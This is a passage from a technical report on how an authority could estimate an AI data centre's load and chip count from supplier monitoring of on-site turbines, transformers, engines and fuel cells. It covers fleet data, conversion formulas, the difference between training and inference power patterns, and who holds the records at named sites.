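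The amount of data has grown in proportion to the number of machines. GE collected 30,000 operating hours of data a day in 2015, and more than 50,000 a day from over 2,500 machines according to its later fact sheet. Both figures work out at about 20 hours per machine per day. If GE counts only hours when a machine is running, the average monitored machine runs more than 80% of the time. GE evidently adds up operating hours across its fleet, so it should be able to produce the total for one site easily.

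Figures for the other makers are vaguer. Siemens Energy's *Customer Technical Support for oil and gas and industrial rotating equipment* refers to "several thousand connected rotating machines", a category that can include compressors and steam turbines as well as gas turbines. Mitsubishi Power has monitoring hubs in Takasago, Nagasaki, Orlando and Alabang in the Philippines, but does not say how many machines they monitor.

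Baker Hughes monitors more than 1,700 machines, and its *iCenter™ Digital Services* lists centres in Houston, Florence and Kuala Lumpur. Much of this work is for plants that liquefy natural gas. In its results for the last quarter of 2025, the company announced a contract to monitor equipment at one such plant, Rio Grande in Texas. Turbines at these plants often drive compressors directly, so there may be no generator output to record.

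All these numbers come from the companies' own marketing, and most are undated. They show that monitoring thousands of turbines is routine, but not how many of those turbines supply AI sites.

### Transformers

A transformer has few moving parts and can run for decades with little repair, so its maker has less reason to collect continuous data. Existing monitoring mostly tracks the transformer's health. Tony McGrail of Doble Engineering, which sells monitoring equipment, told Power Magazine that a main aim is to check the condition of important equipment more often than was once possible.

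Dissolved-gas monitors are a common example. Large transformers usually sit in a tank of oil that insulates and cools them. If part of the insulation overheats or sparks, the oil breaks down and releases gases such as hydrogen and acetylene, which the monitor detects. A rising level of acetylene is a warning of a serious fault. Gas levels don't measure load, because a healthy transformer can carry full load for years with little gas in its oil.

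Current sensors are much more useful for this purpose. Combined with the voltage and power factor, a current reading gives the transformer's load by the same formula used for a generator. Large transformers normally have current sensors because protective equipment needs them to detect short circuits. But the readings usually go to the site's own control room, and the transformer's maker may never receive them.

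The share of transformers that send data to their maker is probably far smaller than the share of large gas turbines that do. According to Kellner's 2018 article, GE's Atlanta centre covered only thermal power plants and battery storage, and its head spoke of transformers as something a similar centre might monitor in future. GE Vernova now says that more than 50,000 of its dissolved-gas monitors are in use worldwide, but many of them may report only to the transformer's owner. In 2026 GE Vernova opened a centre in Casablanca to provide digital services for transformers and other grid equipment. Its announcement did not state how much equipment was connected.

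### Working out a transformer's load from its temperature

If the supplier has a temperature reading but no current, it can still estimate load. Current heats the coils, the coils heat the oil, and the hottest oil collects at the top of the tank. Engineers use a standard relation for how far this top oil rises above the temperature of the surrounding air once conditions have settled:

rise = rated rise × ((1 + R·K²) / (1 + R))ⁿ

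K is the load as a share of the transformer's rating. It is squared because the heat in the coils goes up with the square of the current. R is the heat caused by the load current at full load, divided by the heat that the core gives off whenever the transformer is live. The exponent n depends on how the oil and air circulate.

Rearranging the relation gives the load from an observed rise:

K = √(((1 + R) × (rise / rated rise)^(1/n) − 1) / R)

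Suppose the rated rise is 50 kelvins (K, the same size as degrees Celsius), R is 6 and n is 0.8. The air is at 20°C and the top oil has been steady at 57°C for many hours, so the rise is 37 K, or 0.74 of the rated value. Raising 0.74 to the power 1/0.8 gives 0.686, and multiplying by 7 gives 4.80. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 6 gives 0.634, whose square root is about 0.80, so the transformer is at about 80% of its rating.

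Transformers are rated in megavolt-amperes, which is voltage times current before allowing for the power factor. A transformer rated at 40 megavolt-amperes delivers about 38 MW at full load if the power factor is 0.95.

The same transformer would show these rises at other loads:

| Load, share of rating | Steady top-oil rise |
|---|---|
| 0%, but live | 10.5 K |
| 20% | 12.5 K |
| 40% | 18.1 K |
| 60% | 26.5 K |
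| 80% | 37.2 K |
| 100% | 50.0 K |

A live transformer with no load is still about 10 K warmer than the air. Warm oil therefore shows that the transformer is live, or was until recently, but not that any computers are running. The temperature rise changes little between no load and 20% load, so the method is least accurate at low loads, where an authority might need it most to check that a site is off. An error of 3 K would make an unloaded transformer appear to carry about 25% of its rating. At 80% load, the same error would give an estimate between roughly 74% and 85%.

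The weather can easily cause errors of this size. If the air around the transformer in the example was really at 25°C, the rise was only 32 K and the load about 71%. Hot air from a data hall's cooling system may also make the air beside a nearby transformer warmer than a distant weather station records. Sun, wind and rain change how quickly the tank loses heat.

Many large transformers have cooling fans that start when the oil reaches a set temperature. The oil then cools although the load hasn't changed, so a calculation that doesn't account for the fans will underestimate the load. To avoid this, the supplier needs a record of when the fans ran and the correct rating, rated temperature rise and exponent for each stage of cooling.

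The formula also assumes that the oil has settled at a steady temperature, which takes a long time because there is so much of it. A plausible time constant for a large transformer is three hours, so about 63% of any change happens in the first three hours and 95% within nine. If the load jumps from 40% to 80%, the oil's rise above ambient temperature after one hour is only about 23.5 K, which the formula would convert to a load of 54%.

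An engineer with a continuous record can correct for much of this delay, because how fast the oil warms also depends on the load. Even so, temperature would not show a load that lasted ten minutes, and would be useful mainly for loads that hold steady for most of a day. For example, it could distinguish a site that had run hard all week from one that had been nearly idle.

### Gas engines and fuel cells

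Some AI sites generate power with gas engines, which burn fuel in cylinders as a car engine does. Remote monitoring of these engines works much like that of turbines. The engine maker Waukesha offers a monitoring system, myPlant, that can also give remote access to the engine's controls. That access needs extra credentials, and a customer can require someone on site to approve each connection.

Engines are usually smaller than turbines, so a site needs more of them, and the number running is a better guide to load. Suppose a site has sixty 4 MW engines. If 20 are running, the load can't exceed 80 MW. If 50 are running, the operator probably needs well over 80 MW, since it has little reason to wear out 30 more engines beyond a reserve against failures. Each engine adds 4 MW of capacity, compared with 30 MW for each turbine at the ten-turbine site. A supplier that received only running hours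 from each engine could therefore still follow the site's load fairly closely.

Fuel cells make electricity from gas by a chemical reaction, without burning it or turning a shaft, so they have no fired hours or shaft speed to record. Operators tend to leave the types that run very hot on, because cooling and reheating can damage them, so running hours would be a poor measure of demand. Output is easy to measure because the electronic converters that usually change the cells' direct current to alternating current for the site need voltage and current readings to work. A supplier that receives those readings has a direct measure of each module's load.

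## What electrical load says about computing

Suppose the remote monitoring at the ten-turbine site works well and shows the service company that eight turbines are delivering 22.5 MW each, or 180 MW in all. An authority would want to convert that load into a number of AI chips. The calculation is simple, but every figure in it other than the load is an assumption about a building that the service company's staff may never have entered.

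### From megawatts to chips

Some of the 180 MW never reaches a computer. Chillers, pumps and fans use it to carry heat out of the building, lighting takes a little, and some turns to heat in transformers and power supplies. The industry measures this overhead with a ratio called power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = total facility power / computer power

Computer power, which the industry calls IT power, covers the servers, the network equipment between them and the storage. If the PUE is 1.25, the computers get 144 MW. Dividing by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the server around it, gives the number of chips:

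180 MW / 1.25 = 144 MW

144,000 kW / 1.3 kW ≈ 111,000 H100-equivalents

144,000 kW / 1.0 kW = 144,000 H100-equivalents

The figure of 1.3 kW comes from Scher and Thiergart, who put the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW. The figure of 1.0 kW comes from Koopmanschap and Barten, who put a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 MW. Both cite the same datasheet for the DGX H100, a server with eight H100s. NVIDIA lists the server's maximum draw as 10.2 kW, or 1.275 kW per chip.

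Scher and Thiergart evidently rounded this to 1.3. Koopmanschap and Barten don't show a derivation, but they were comparing facilities of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 chips, so they only needed an order of magnitude. The gap between 111,000 and 144,000 is therefore probably due to rounding, and 111,000 is the better estimate.

Even that may be too high. NVIDIA also lists the server's heat output as 38,557 BTU per hour, or 11.3 kW. A server can't give off more heat than the electricity it takes in, so one of NVIDIA's two figures must be wrong or out of date. If 11.3 kW is the true maximum, 144 MW would run about 102,000 H100s. The server's draw also leaves out network switches and storage elsewhere in the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the organisation estimates the size of data centres, adds 14% for this equipment. That raises the 1.275 kW per chip to 1.45 kW and lowers the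 total to about 99,000.

Newkirk and colleagues' ratio of 131 MW per 100,000 H100s, including cooling, would give 137,000 H100s. That ratio leaves almost no power for cooling if the servers draw NVIDIA's listed maximum, so Newkirk and colleagues probably assumed a lower draw.

The PUE is uncertain too. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 at peak demand for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. It notes that Google averaged 1.09 across its data centres in 2025, while the Uptime Institute, an industry body, reports an average of 1.44 for data centres of 30 MW or more. AI facilities tend to have lower PUEs than other data centres. Epoch AI's *Estimation* cites an American survey that found an average of 1.14 for specialised AI facilities in 2023, against 1.43 for all data centres. At 1.3 kW per chip, a PUE of 1.09 would mean 127,000 H100s at the site, and a PUE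 of 1.44 would mean 96,000.

The ratio also changes with the weather, because cooling takes more power on a hot day. If the site's PUE is 1.15 in January and 1.3 in July (assumed values), the same 144 MW of computing would need 166 MW from the turbines in winter and 187 MW in summer.

A measured load would still improve on what outside observers usually have. Epoch AI often has to estimate a site's power from satellite images of its cooling equipment, and expects these estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Turbine data could remove most of that error. It wouldn't show which chips the site uses, and the type of chip can change an estimate of computing capacity by much more.

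### The same load on 2026 hardware

Epoch AI counts a site's H100-equivalents by dividing the combined theoretical maximum speed of its AI chips, in calculations with 8-bit numbers, by the speed of one H100, which is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. A newer chip can therefore count as several H100-equivalents.

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, which went into full production in 2026, is a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs. Each GPU performs 17.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on the same measure, so it counts as 8.8 H100-equivalents. NVIDIA puts 40,000 of these GPUs in a 100 MW facility, or 2.5 kW per GPU. That is nearly twice the power of an H100 and its share of the server, but only 0.28 kW per H100-equivalent.

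NVIDIA's specification is unclear about whether the 100 MW includes cooling. If it does, the site's full 180 MW would run 72,000 Rubin chips. If the 100 MW covers only the computers, the 144 MW available to the site's computers would run 57,600.

| Assumption about the chips | Chips on a 180 MW load | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| H100s at 1.45 kW, with outside network and storage | 99,000 | 99,000 |
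| H100s at 1.3 kW | 111,000 | 111,000 |
| H100s at 1.0 kW | 144,000 | 144,000 |
| Rubin, if NVIDIA's 100 MW excludes cooling | 57,600 | 509,000 |
| Rubin, if NVIDIA's 100 MW includes cooling | 72,000 | 637,000 |

With the newer hardware, the site would have about half as many chips and around five times the computing speed. The Rubin figures are the vendor's theoretical maximums, and most operating sites have older chips or a mixture. But the average has already moved a long way from the H100. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports an estimate that the world's AI chips came to more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 and needed more than 10,000 MW, or roughly 0.67 kW per H100-equivalent.

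The ratio of computing capacity to power can change just as much at a single site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of computer power. Epoch AI projects that it will have 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. An observer who saw the load rise by two-thirds and kept using the old ratio would estimate 332,000, little more than a third of the projected total.

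### Why the result is nearer a ceiling than a count

If the authority knows the site uses H100s, it can estimate that 180 MW could run at most about 111,000 of them at full power. The true number is probably lower because other equipment shares the supply. For instance, if ordinary servers for websites and business software use 20 MW of the 144 MW, the rest can power only about 95,000 H100s.

Idle chips also draw power. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that an H100's draw falls by about 80% when it stops calculating, to about a fifth of its maximum. If the whole server's draw falls by the same proportion, a site could draw 144 MW with 101,000 H100s at full power and another 50,000 idle. The calculation would give 111,000 chips, which is 10,000 more than are working and 40,000 fewer than are installed.

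The second error matters if an agreement limits the hardware a company may own. According to Epoch AI, AI data centres typically draw 60 to 80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. If 180 MW is the site's average over a year, its capacity is probably between 225 and 300 MW, enough for 138,000 to 185,000 H100s. An authority estimating installed hardware should therefore use the highest load the site has sustained, though even that may be an underestimate.

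Without knowing the chip type, the authority would have to calculate its ceiling from the most efficient chips the site could have. For 180 MW in 2026, the ceiling would be about 637,000 H100-equivalents, and a site full of H100s would have less than a fifth of that computing capacity. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing speed per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year, which would double the ceiling for a fixed load about every 18 months.

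At a declared site, the authority can use what Scher and Thiergart call "power accounting", in which inspectors work out how much power the declared chips should draw and compare it with the actual load. Suppose the owner has declared 100,000 H100s. At 1.3 kW each and a PUE of 1.25, they should draw 162.5 MW, so a load of 180 MW leaves 17.5 MW unexplained. The difference could come from another 10,800 H100s or, if NVIDIA's power figure includes cooling, from 7,000 Rubin chips, equivalent to about 62,000 H100s. But a PUE of 1.38 instead of 1.25 would also explain it, with no extra chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that the method is difficult at sites that mix old and new chips, or AI chips with other computers.

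### Electricity from other sources

All of this assumes that the eight turbines supply the whole site. If a grid connection provides another 100 MW, the site is drawing 280 MW and could run 172,000 H100s at a PUE of 1.25, not 111,000. Fuel cells, solar panels or another maker's turbines would also make the estimate too low. If the site had moved to the grid and kept its turbines for emergencies, the service company would see no load while the computers ran at full power.

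An estimate of computing based on turbine output can also be too high, because a site with a grid connection may sell some of its electricity.

The turbine data gives a minimum for the site's electricity use, provided the site isn't exporting power, while the conversion to chips gives a maximum number of chips per megawatt. Multiplying the two gives an estimate that could be too high or too low. To get a true maximum, the authority needs readings from every source of power. At some sites, these readings might be easier to get from the transformers that feed the data halls.

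### How training differs from inference

A site's power draw also varies from second to second, and the pattern depends partly on what the chips are doing. The best public evidence comes from *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), in which engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA published power readings from a large training job on racks of H100 servers.

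In training, each chip works through its own share of the data and calculates how the model should change. The chips then combine their results, and none can continue until the exchange is finished. A chip's power draw is close to its rated maximum while it calculates and close to idle while it communicates. This cycle repeats anywhere from more than once a second to once every few tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. In the published readings, most of the variation in power was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. Power also dips, less frequently, when the job saves a copy of the model so that a hardware failure doesn't destroy weeks of work.

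Because the chips' power draw rises and falls together, the whole site's load does too. Choukse and colleagues write that a single data centre's draw can swing by tens of megawatts. Jensen and colleagues at Stanford give the example of a job on 50,000 chips whose draw falls from 35 MW to 7 MW whenever the chips communicate. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and they appear to count only the chips, at 700 watts each, without the rest of the server.

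Inference, the work of answering users' requests, should look different. Choukse and colleagues measured only training, so the comparison rests on reasoning from how inference works. Requests arrive at different times and different servers handle them, so one server's peak tends to coincide with another's dip. If N servers vary independently, the variation in their total grows only with the square root of N:

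variation of total = variation of one server × √N

The site has 111,000 H100s in about 13,900 servers of eight. If each server spends half its time at full power and half at 20%, the servers draw about 86 MW in total on average. That total typically varies by only about 0.5 MW if the servers switch independently, but it jumps between 144 MW and 29 MW if they all switch together.

Inference requests aren't fully independent of one another, because more people use AI services during the day than at night. A load that rises every morning and falls every evening might suggest inference, but an operator could flatten that pattern by running other work at night. Some training also produces a load that resembles inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the results, and the chips generating the attempts don't have to be synchronized.

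Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to classify a site's work from its power use if a government were trying to disguise the work. They are more hopeful if inspectors get temporary access to the code, because the inspectors could then match known jobs to their power patterns.

### Smoothing the swings

Operators have good reasons to remove the rhythm of training from their electrical load even if nobody is monitoring the site. Utilities limit how fast a customer's load can change, and rapid swings can damage generators. Choukse and colleagues explain that long turbine shafts have natural twisting frequencies from about 7 cycles per second upwards, and that generators in the same plant can start to oscillate against each other at 1 to 2.5 cycles per second. The second range overlaps with the rhythm of training, so training could set off these oscillations at a site that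 runs on a row of its own turbines.

Some remedies keep the chips busy when they would otherwise pause. Choukse and colleagues built software called Firefly that gives a chip meaningless multiplications whenever its activity drops, and can hold the chip's power draw at up to 100% of its rated maximum. NVIDIA's GB200 system has a similar hardware feature that keeps power from falling below a chosen floor. When Choukse and colleagues simulated a 90% floor on their training data, the job used 10.5% more energy.

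With a 90% floor, each chip draws between 90 and 100% of its maximum power during a job, so dividing the total load by one chip's maximum gives a fairly accurate count of active chips. But the load no longer shows when those chips are calculating and when they are waiting, and a training run produces much the same flat line as any other steady job.

Batteries achieve a similar result without wasting the energy. They charge when the chips pause and discharge when they start again. Jensen and colleagues' design, *EasyRider*, puts batteries and electrical filters beside each rack, and was tested on a 10 kW prototype. It spreads a sudden change in load over thirty seconds or more, so the load on equipment further up the line changes only gradually. Other recent designs include hybrid storage on the supply side, proposed in *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026), and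 filters, the subject of *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026).

### What reaches each generator

Identical turbines under ordinary speed control share the load roughly equally. Without smoothing, a 115 MW swing across eight turbines would therefore change the load on each by about 14 MW, perhaps once a second. Jensen and colleagues say a fast gas turbine can change its output by 10 to 20 MW per minute, so a site without a grid connection could not run with these unsmoothed swings.

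Their batteries would leave much less for the turbines to handle. The rule that controls the batteries is equivalent to a simple filter, and the share of a regular swing that gets through it is:

share remaining = 1 / √(1 + (2πfT)²)

Here f is the number of swings per second and T is the filter's time constant in seconds. The 10-second time constant assumed here would spread a sudden change over about half a minute, as the prototype does. At one swing per second, the filter leaves 1.6% of the swing. The 115 MW swing becomes 1.8 MW, or about 0.2 MW at each of the eight turbines, which would be hard to tell from ordinary noise.

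Slower swings are harder to remove because the batteries have to hold the energy for longer. The power trace that Jensen and colleagues used for testing has its largest dips about every 22 seconds. For a swing that slow, the filter would let through about a third of it, or up to 4.7 MW per turbine if the load rose and fell evenly. The remaining swing would still be too fast for the turbines, so a site without a grid connection would need more storage.

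The service company also needs more than two readings per cycle to follow a repeating pattern. An archive like GE's, with perhaps one reading every 11 seconds, is too slow to track anything that repeats faster than every 22 seconds. Sensor data at 2.3 readings per second could show a cycle of about one second, but only if the batteries hadn't smoothed it too much to detect.

The position of the batteries affects where the swings in load can be measured. If the site has one large battery near the turbines, the swings still pass through the transformers and cables between the battery and the racks, where a current sensor could record them. If each rack has its own battery, that battery absorbs the swings before they reach those transformers.

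Storage is much less likely to hide the start or end of a job. Choukse and colleagues consider enough batteries for these rare events too expensive, and propose that the chips raise and lower their power gradually instead. At the ten-turbine site, a large job that started on Monday and crashed on Thursday might appear as a slow rise in every turbine's output, three days of nearly constant load, and then a fall. The supplier would know when something large had started and ended, but not what it was.

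### Cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chip factories

Cryptocurrency mines are the closest match to AI sites among other places that use a great deal of electricity around the clock. A mine is a building full of computers that perform repetitive calculations to earn digital currency. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2024 count by the US Energy Information Administration that found 137 mines in the United States, with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW. The mines averaged 75 MW each and some had as much as 500 MW, so an AI site drawing 180 MW is well within their range.

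Cryptocurrency mines may switch off when electricity is expensive, because mining is only worthwhile if the currency earned exceeds the power bill. An AI company with billions of dollars of chips has much less reason to switch off, so these shutdowns can sometimes identify a mine. This clue is weaker at a site with its own turbines, where the price of electricity doesn't change from hour to hour. Some mining companies have also converted their sites to AI, and the turbines could carry much the same load before and after.

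Koopmanschap and Barten also list smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants among the industries with continuous loads. An aluminium smelter keeps its load steady because the metal in its cells would solidify if the power stayed off for long. Chip factories run day and night, partly because their clean rooms need constant air filtering and temperature control. Turbine readings alone would not distinguish a smelter or chip factory from a data centre, but a satellite image or a visit often would, because neither looks much like a data centre from outside and a smelter needs regular deliveries of raw material.

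The service company will often know what its customer does, and there is little doubt about a declared site's use. Uncertainty about the type of computing matters most at an undeclared site, where the owner can claim the building is a cryptocurrency mine. A steady 180 MW load would be consistent with that claim.

### What an authority could conclude

Load is good evidence that a site is active. A generator test may last a few hours or days, but a 180 MW load that lasts several weeks means something on the site, or on the grid it exports to, is using the power. If an inspection or a satellite image has already shown that the site is an AI data centre, the computers are almost certainly on.

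Growth is a little harder to establish. If the site's highest weekly load rises from 180 MW one July to 240 MW the next, the owner has either added equipment or is running the existing equipment harder. Comparing the same month in each year removes most of the weather's effect. Computing power can also grow while the load stays constant. If the owner replaced 111,000 H100s with Rubin chips on the same 144 MW, the site's H100-equivalents would more than quadruple without any change at the turbines.

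A fall in load can confirm a shutdown if the authority has readings from every power source and the load falls to nearly zero. The 111,000 H100s would draw about 29 MW when idle, excluding cooling. A drop from 180 MW to 35 MW would suggest that the chips were idle but still switched on, and the operator could resume computing at once.

Load can also show that a site is below a limit on computing hardware in active use. Suppose an agreement allows 100,000 H100-equivalents. At the efficiency that NVIDIA gives for Rubin, running that many takes at least 28 MW, so a site that never draws more than 28 MW from all sources is very probably within the limit. To show that a site is above the limit, the authority has to assume inefficient equipment. With H100s at full power, 14% extra for network and storage, and a PUE of 1.44, the limit corresponds to about 209 MW. A load above that would indicate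 a violation only if other evidence showed that the power was going to AI chips at least as efficient as the H100. Between 28 and 209 MW, load can't show whether the site is within the limit. An agreement that set its limit in megawatts would avoid this problem, although the amount of computing it allowed would grow as chips improved.

Electrical load can't show who is using the computers. Epoch AI notes that AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from cloud companies, often under secret arrangements, and that even a perfect analysis of a data centre might not reveal the user.

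Electrical load also can't show whether the site is following rules on training. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above a fixed number of operations, with limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. If the site's 111,000 H100s ran at 40% of their theoretical speed, a typical figure for training, they would reach the lowest limit in a little over three hours and the highest in about 132 days. A site that drew a steady 180 MW for six months could have broken all four limits or spent the whole time answering users' questions. It could also have contributed to a larger run spread over several sites, in which case even a complete record of its own load would cover only part of the run.

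## Which AI sites have a supplier who can see them

Records of running hours and load help an authority only if a company outside the site holds them. Most AI facilities still run on grid power, so the makers of gas turbines and engines probably have no useful record of them. A growing minority generate their own power, and whether an outside company holds records for those sites depends on who owns and maintains the machines.

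### Estimating coverage

Coverage is the share of AI facility power that passes through equipment whose operating data reach an outside service company:

coverage = power through equipment that reports to a service company / total AI facility power

The equipment also has to serve an identifiable site, which rules out power plants that feed the grid.

There seems to be no published figure for coverage, but two totals give a rough upper limit for on-site generation. Thomas, in *Bypassing the Grid*, counts 1,990 MW operating at four American data centres in mid-2026. He runs Cleanview, a research firm that traces these projects through permits, company filings and satellite images. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips the major makers had sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts (GW, or thousands of megawatts) at full power. That includes cooling and other overhead. The chips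 alone would draw about 12 GW, which probably explains the lower figure of 10 GW that The Decoder reported. The upper limit is then:

1.99 GW / 30 GW ≈ 6.6%

The two totals don't match well. Epoch AI's is worldwide and ends in 2025, while Thomas counted American sites half a year later and included spare turbines. The geographic difference may not matter much, since BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, also found about 2 GW of on-site gas power operating at data centres worldwide, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026).

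The limit has risen since then, because on-site capacity in operation nearly doubled between June and October, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*. Just under 4 GW would be about 13% of 30 GW, but the true limit is lower because companies have also installed many more chips in 2026.

Actual coverage could be anywhere between zero and the limit, because nobody has published the share of these machines that send data to a service company. One operator, Elon Musk's company xAI, had 1,498 MW of the mid-2026 total at its two Colossus sites near Memphis. If no outside company received data from those turbines, the limit for mid-2026 would fall from 6.6% to 1.6%.

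Transformers could greatly increase coverage, since nearly all the power AI sites use passes through large ones. But there is apparently no public count of how many transformers at AI sites send data to their manufacturers, and the general evidence suggests that few do.

The table shows who would normally hold the records under four common arrangements. The entries follow from how each arrangement works, and a particular contract could differ.

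| Arrangement | Who sees running hours | Who sees load |
|---|---|---|
| Grid power with backup generators | The generators' service company, for tests and power cuts only | The utility |
| Turbines that the site's operator owns and the maker services | The operator and the maker | The operator, and the maker if it monitors output |
| Machines that a power company owns and runs | The power company, and usually whoever services its machines | The power company |
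| Machines that an independent firm or the operator's own staff maintain | The firm or the staff | The operator, and the firm if it monitors output |

### Grid power with backup generators

A typical data centre has a grid connection and diesel generators that start if the grid fails. A service company may monitor those generators closely and still learn almost nothing about the computers. If the operator tests each generator for an hour a month, each one runs for 12 hours a year, while the computers may run for all 8,760. The utility's meter is the obvious place to look for the site's electrical load.

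Sites that begin with their own gas generators may later be connected to the grid. Meta's data centre in El Paso will run on 813 small gas generators for its first five years, and the local utility will then probably seek to connect the generators to its grid. At OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, the turbines can become backup once the grid connection is large and reliable enough.

### Turbines that the site's operator owns

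The closest real match to the ten-turbine site is in Sterling, Virginia. The local utility told Vantage Data Centers that a connection would take years, so Vantage brought in eight turbines, with a combined capacity of 132 MW, from Caterpillar's subsidiary Solar Turbines. The turbines have supplied all of the site's power since September 2025, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. Solar Turbines would know the whole site's load if it monitored the output of all eight, but the two companies don't appear to have published the terms that determine whether it does.

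At Abilene, a turbine maker would see much less. The developer, Crusoe, finished ten turbines there in January 2026 with a total capacity of 360 MW. Thomas reports that the site uses GE Vernova turbines of about 34 MW and Solar Turbines units of 38 MW, and the average of 36 MW suggests a mixture of the two. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the campus's computer power at about 824 MW in November. With a PUE of 1.2, the whole site would need:

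824 MW × 1.2 ≈ 989 MW

360 MW / 989 MW ≈ 36%

Unless Crusoe has added turbines at Abilene since January, the two makers together could see at most about 36% of the site's full load, and each would see only the part its own turbines supply. That share could rise, because Crusoe has ordered 29 turbines from GE Vernova, though some may be for other sites.

The equipment at the Colossus sites is even more mixed. xAI has bought or leased dozens of mobile turbines, and satellite images show nearly 60 turbines across the two sites. Thomas identifies machines from GE Vernova and Solar Turbines, and xAI's first mobile generators came from the power company VoltaGrid. An authority might have to ask all three companies for records and then work out which machines had stayed on site. The rental companies could help because they need to know where their machines are.

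### When a power company owns the machines

At some sites, a separate company owns the turbines or engines and sells the electricity. This is probably the most favourable arrangement for an authority, because the seller's staff usually run the plant and the seller can therefore see the load without an optional monitoring service.

Kodiak Gas Services (2026) announced one such contract in September, to supply 76 MW to a data centre in West Texas for six years using about 40 gas engines. Each engine supplies about 1.9 MW, small enough for the number running to follow the load closely. At a PUE of 1.25 and 1.3 kW per chip, the full 76 MW could support about 47,000 H100s. Kodiak expects to start installing the engines in the last quarter of 2026, so it has no load to report yet.

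Kodiak's announcement also suggests that a power seller may know who is behind a site when the public doesn't. It doesn't name the data-centre operator or the cloud company that will use the building, but it describes the cloud company as investment-grade and states that a chip designer has guaranteed the operator's lease. A company that commits 40 engines for six years has good reason to find out whether its customer can pay, while a service company that sends a technician twice a year has much less reason to ask who rents the computers.

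Meta's projects in Ohio are larger. Williams, a gas pipeline company, is building two 200 MW plants for Meta's Socrates campuses in New Albany, and a 350 MW plant at Bowling Green under a ten-year energy service agreement. The Bowling Green plant will have turbines from both Solar Turbines and Siemens, along with 176 large Tesla batteries. Williams is building it to run separately from the grid, so Williams should be able to follow the site's whole load. Solar Turbines and Siemens would each see only part of that load, even if each monitored every machine it supplied.

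The fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy has a ten-year agreement with Nebius, which rents AI computing to other companies. Nebius will pay up to $2.6 billion in service fees, and the first phase has 328 MW of fuel cells, of which about 250 MW is guaranteed. If the whole sum pays for that phase, the cost is about $119 per megawatt-hour at the guaranteed output:

$2.6 billion / (250 MW × 87,600 hours) ≈ $119 per MWh

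The fee seems far too high for maintenance alone. It probably also covers the use of the fuel cells, which would put Bloom, or an investor working with it, in much the same position as a power seller. Since Bloom guarantees a level of output, it would almost certainly need to measure that output.

The largest of these ventures is still years from supplying gas-fired power. The American utility PPL and the investment firm Blackstone Infrastructure formed a company to build, own and operate gas plants for data centres under long-term agreements (PPL, 2025). By August 2026 it had secured 5 GW of gas turbines (Howland, 2026, *PPL-Blackstone joint venture secures 5 GW of gas turbines for data centers*). The venture, now called Invitium Energy, has agreed the main terms for supplying a planned data centre in Salem Township, Pennsylvania, for 20 years. The project would have about 2 GW of capacity,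 but its gas plants would not start until 2032 and 2033 (NewsBreak, *PPL outlines plans for new power plants*).

Under the proposed terms, the customer, QTS, would make regular payments to cover the cost of building and operating the plants, plus separate payments for fuel and other running costs. The regular payments would show little about how much the plants were used, but the fuel payments would rise and fall with output. An authority with only the invoices would therefore need the fuel charges to judge use.

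These will be combined-cycle plants, which use the hot exhaust from gas turbines to make steam for another turbine that typically produces about a third of the electricity. A company that monitored only the gas turbines would miss that third unless it also had the plant's total output. If Invitium connects a plant to the grid, the plant's output may differ from the data centre's load. A grid connection seems likely at some sites, since PPL (2026) says the venture is meant to improve the balance of supply and demand across the region.

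### Dealers, refurbishers and in-house crews

The company that made an engine may not be the one that maintains it. At the Monarch campus in West Virginia, the developer has ordered 2 GW of Caterpillar engines, but a Caterpillar dealer, Boyd CAT, will deliver them and provide long-term service, according to Technology Magazine's *How AIP and Caterpillar Fuel the AI Data Centre Power Shift*. At roughly 2 MW per engine, Boyd CAT could be maintaining about a thousand of them. An authority that asked only Caterpillar might get the delivery records but not the maintenance history.

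The same is probably true of many engines made by the Austrian company INNIO. The power-equipment company Rehlko has secured about 1.25 GW of INNIO engines over three years, largely for data centres. Clarke Energy, a Rehlko business, will deliver and maintain them. POWER Magazine's *Rehlko, INNIO Have Deal For 1.25 GW of Gas Engine Capacity*, which Rehlko's communications team contributed, puts Clarke's installed base at more than 10 GW. It says in one place that many of those engines have long-term service agreements and implies in another that they all do, and the first claim is safer. INNIO might still receive readings from the Rehlko engines through its myPlant monitoring system, even though Clarke does the maintenance.

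The 1.25 GW can't yet count towards coverage because the agreement secures engines without assigning them to particular sites, and some may go to grid projects.

The maker's sales records can be misleading when turbines are resold. Fermi America, which plans a huge campus in Texas, bought three used GE turbines from an industrial site in New Jersey and six unused Siemens turbines that a gas-export company had originally ordered. The makers' original sales records would list those earlier customers. A new service agreement would correct the location, but it wouldn't show that an AI facility was running. Cleanview found no noticeable construction at Fermi's site for months, because the company had not signed a tenant.

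ProEnergy rebuilds engines from Boeing 747s as 50 MW power turbines. Crusoe has permits for 13 of them at a campus for Google. GE designed the original engine, but after the rebuild ProEnergy is a more likely source of service records than GE.

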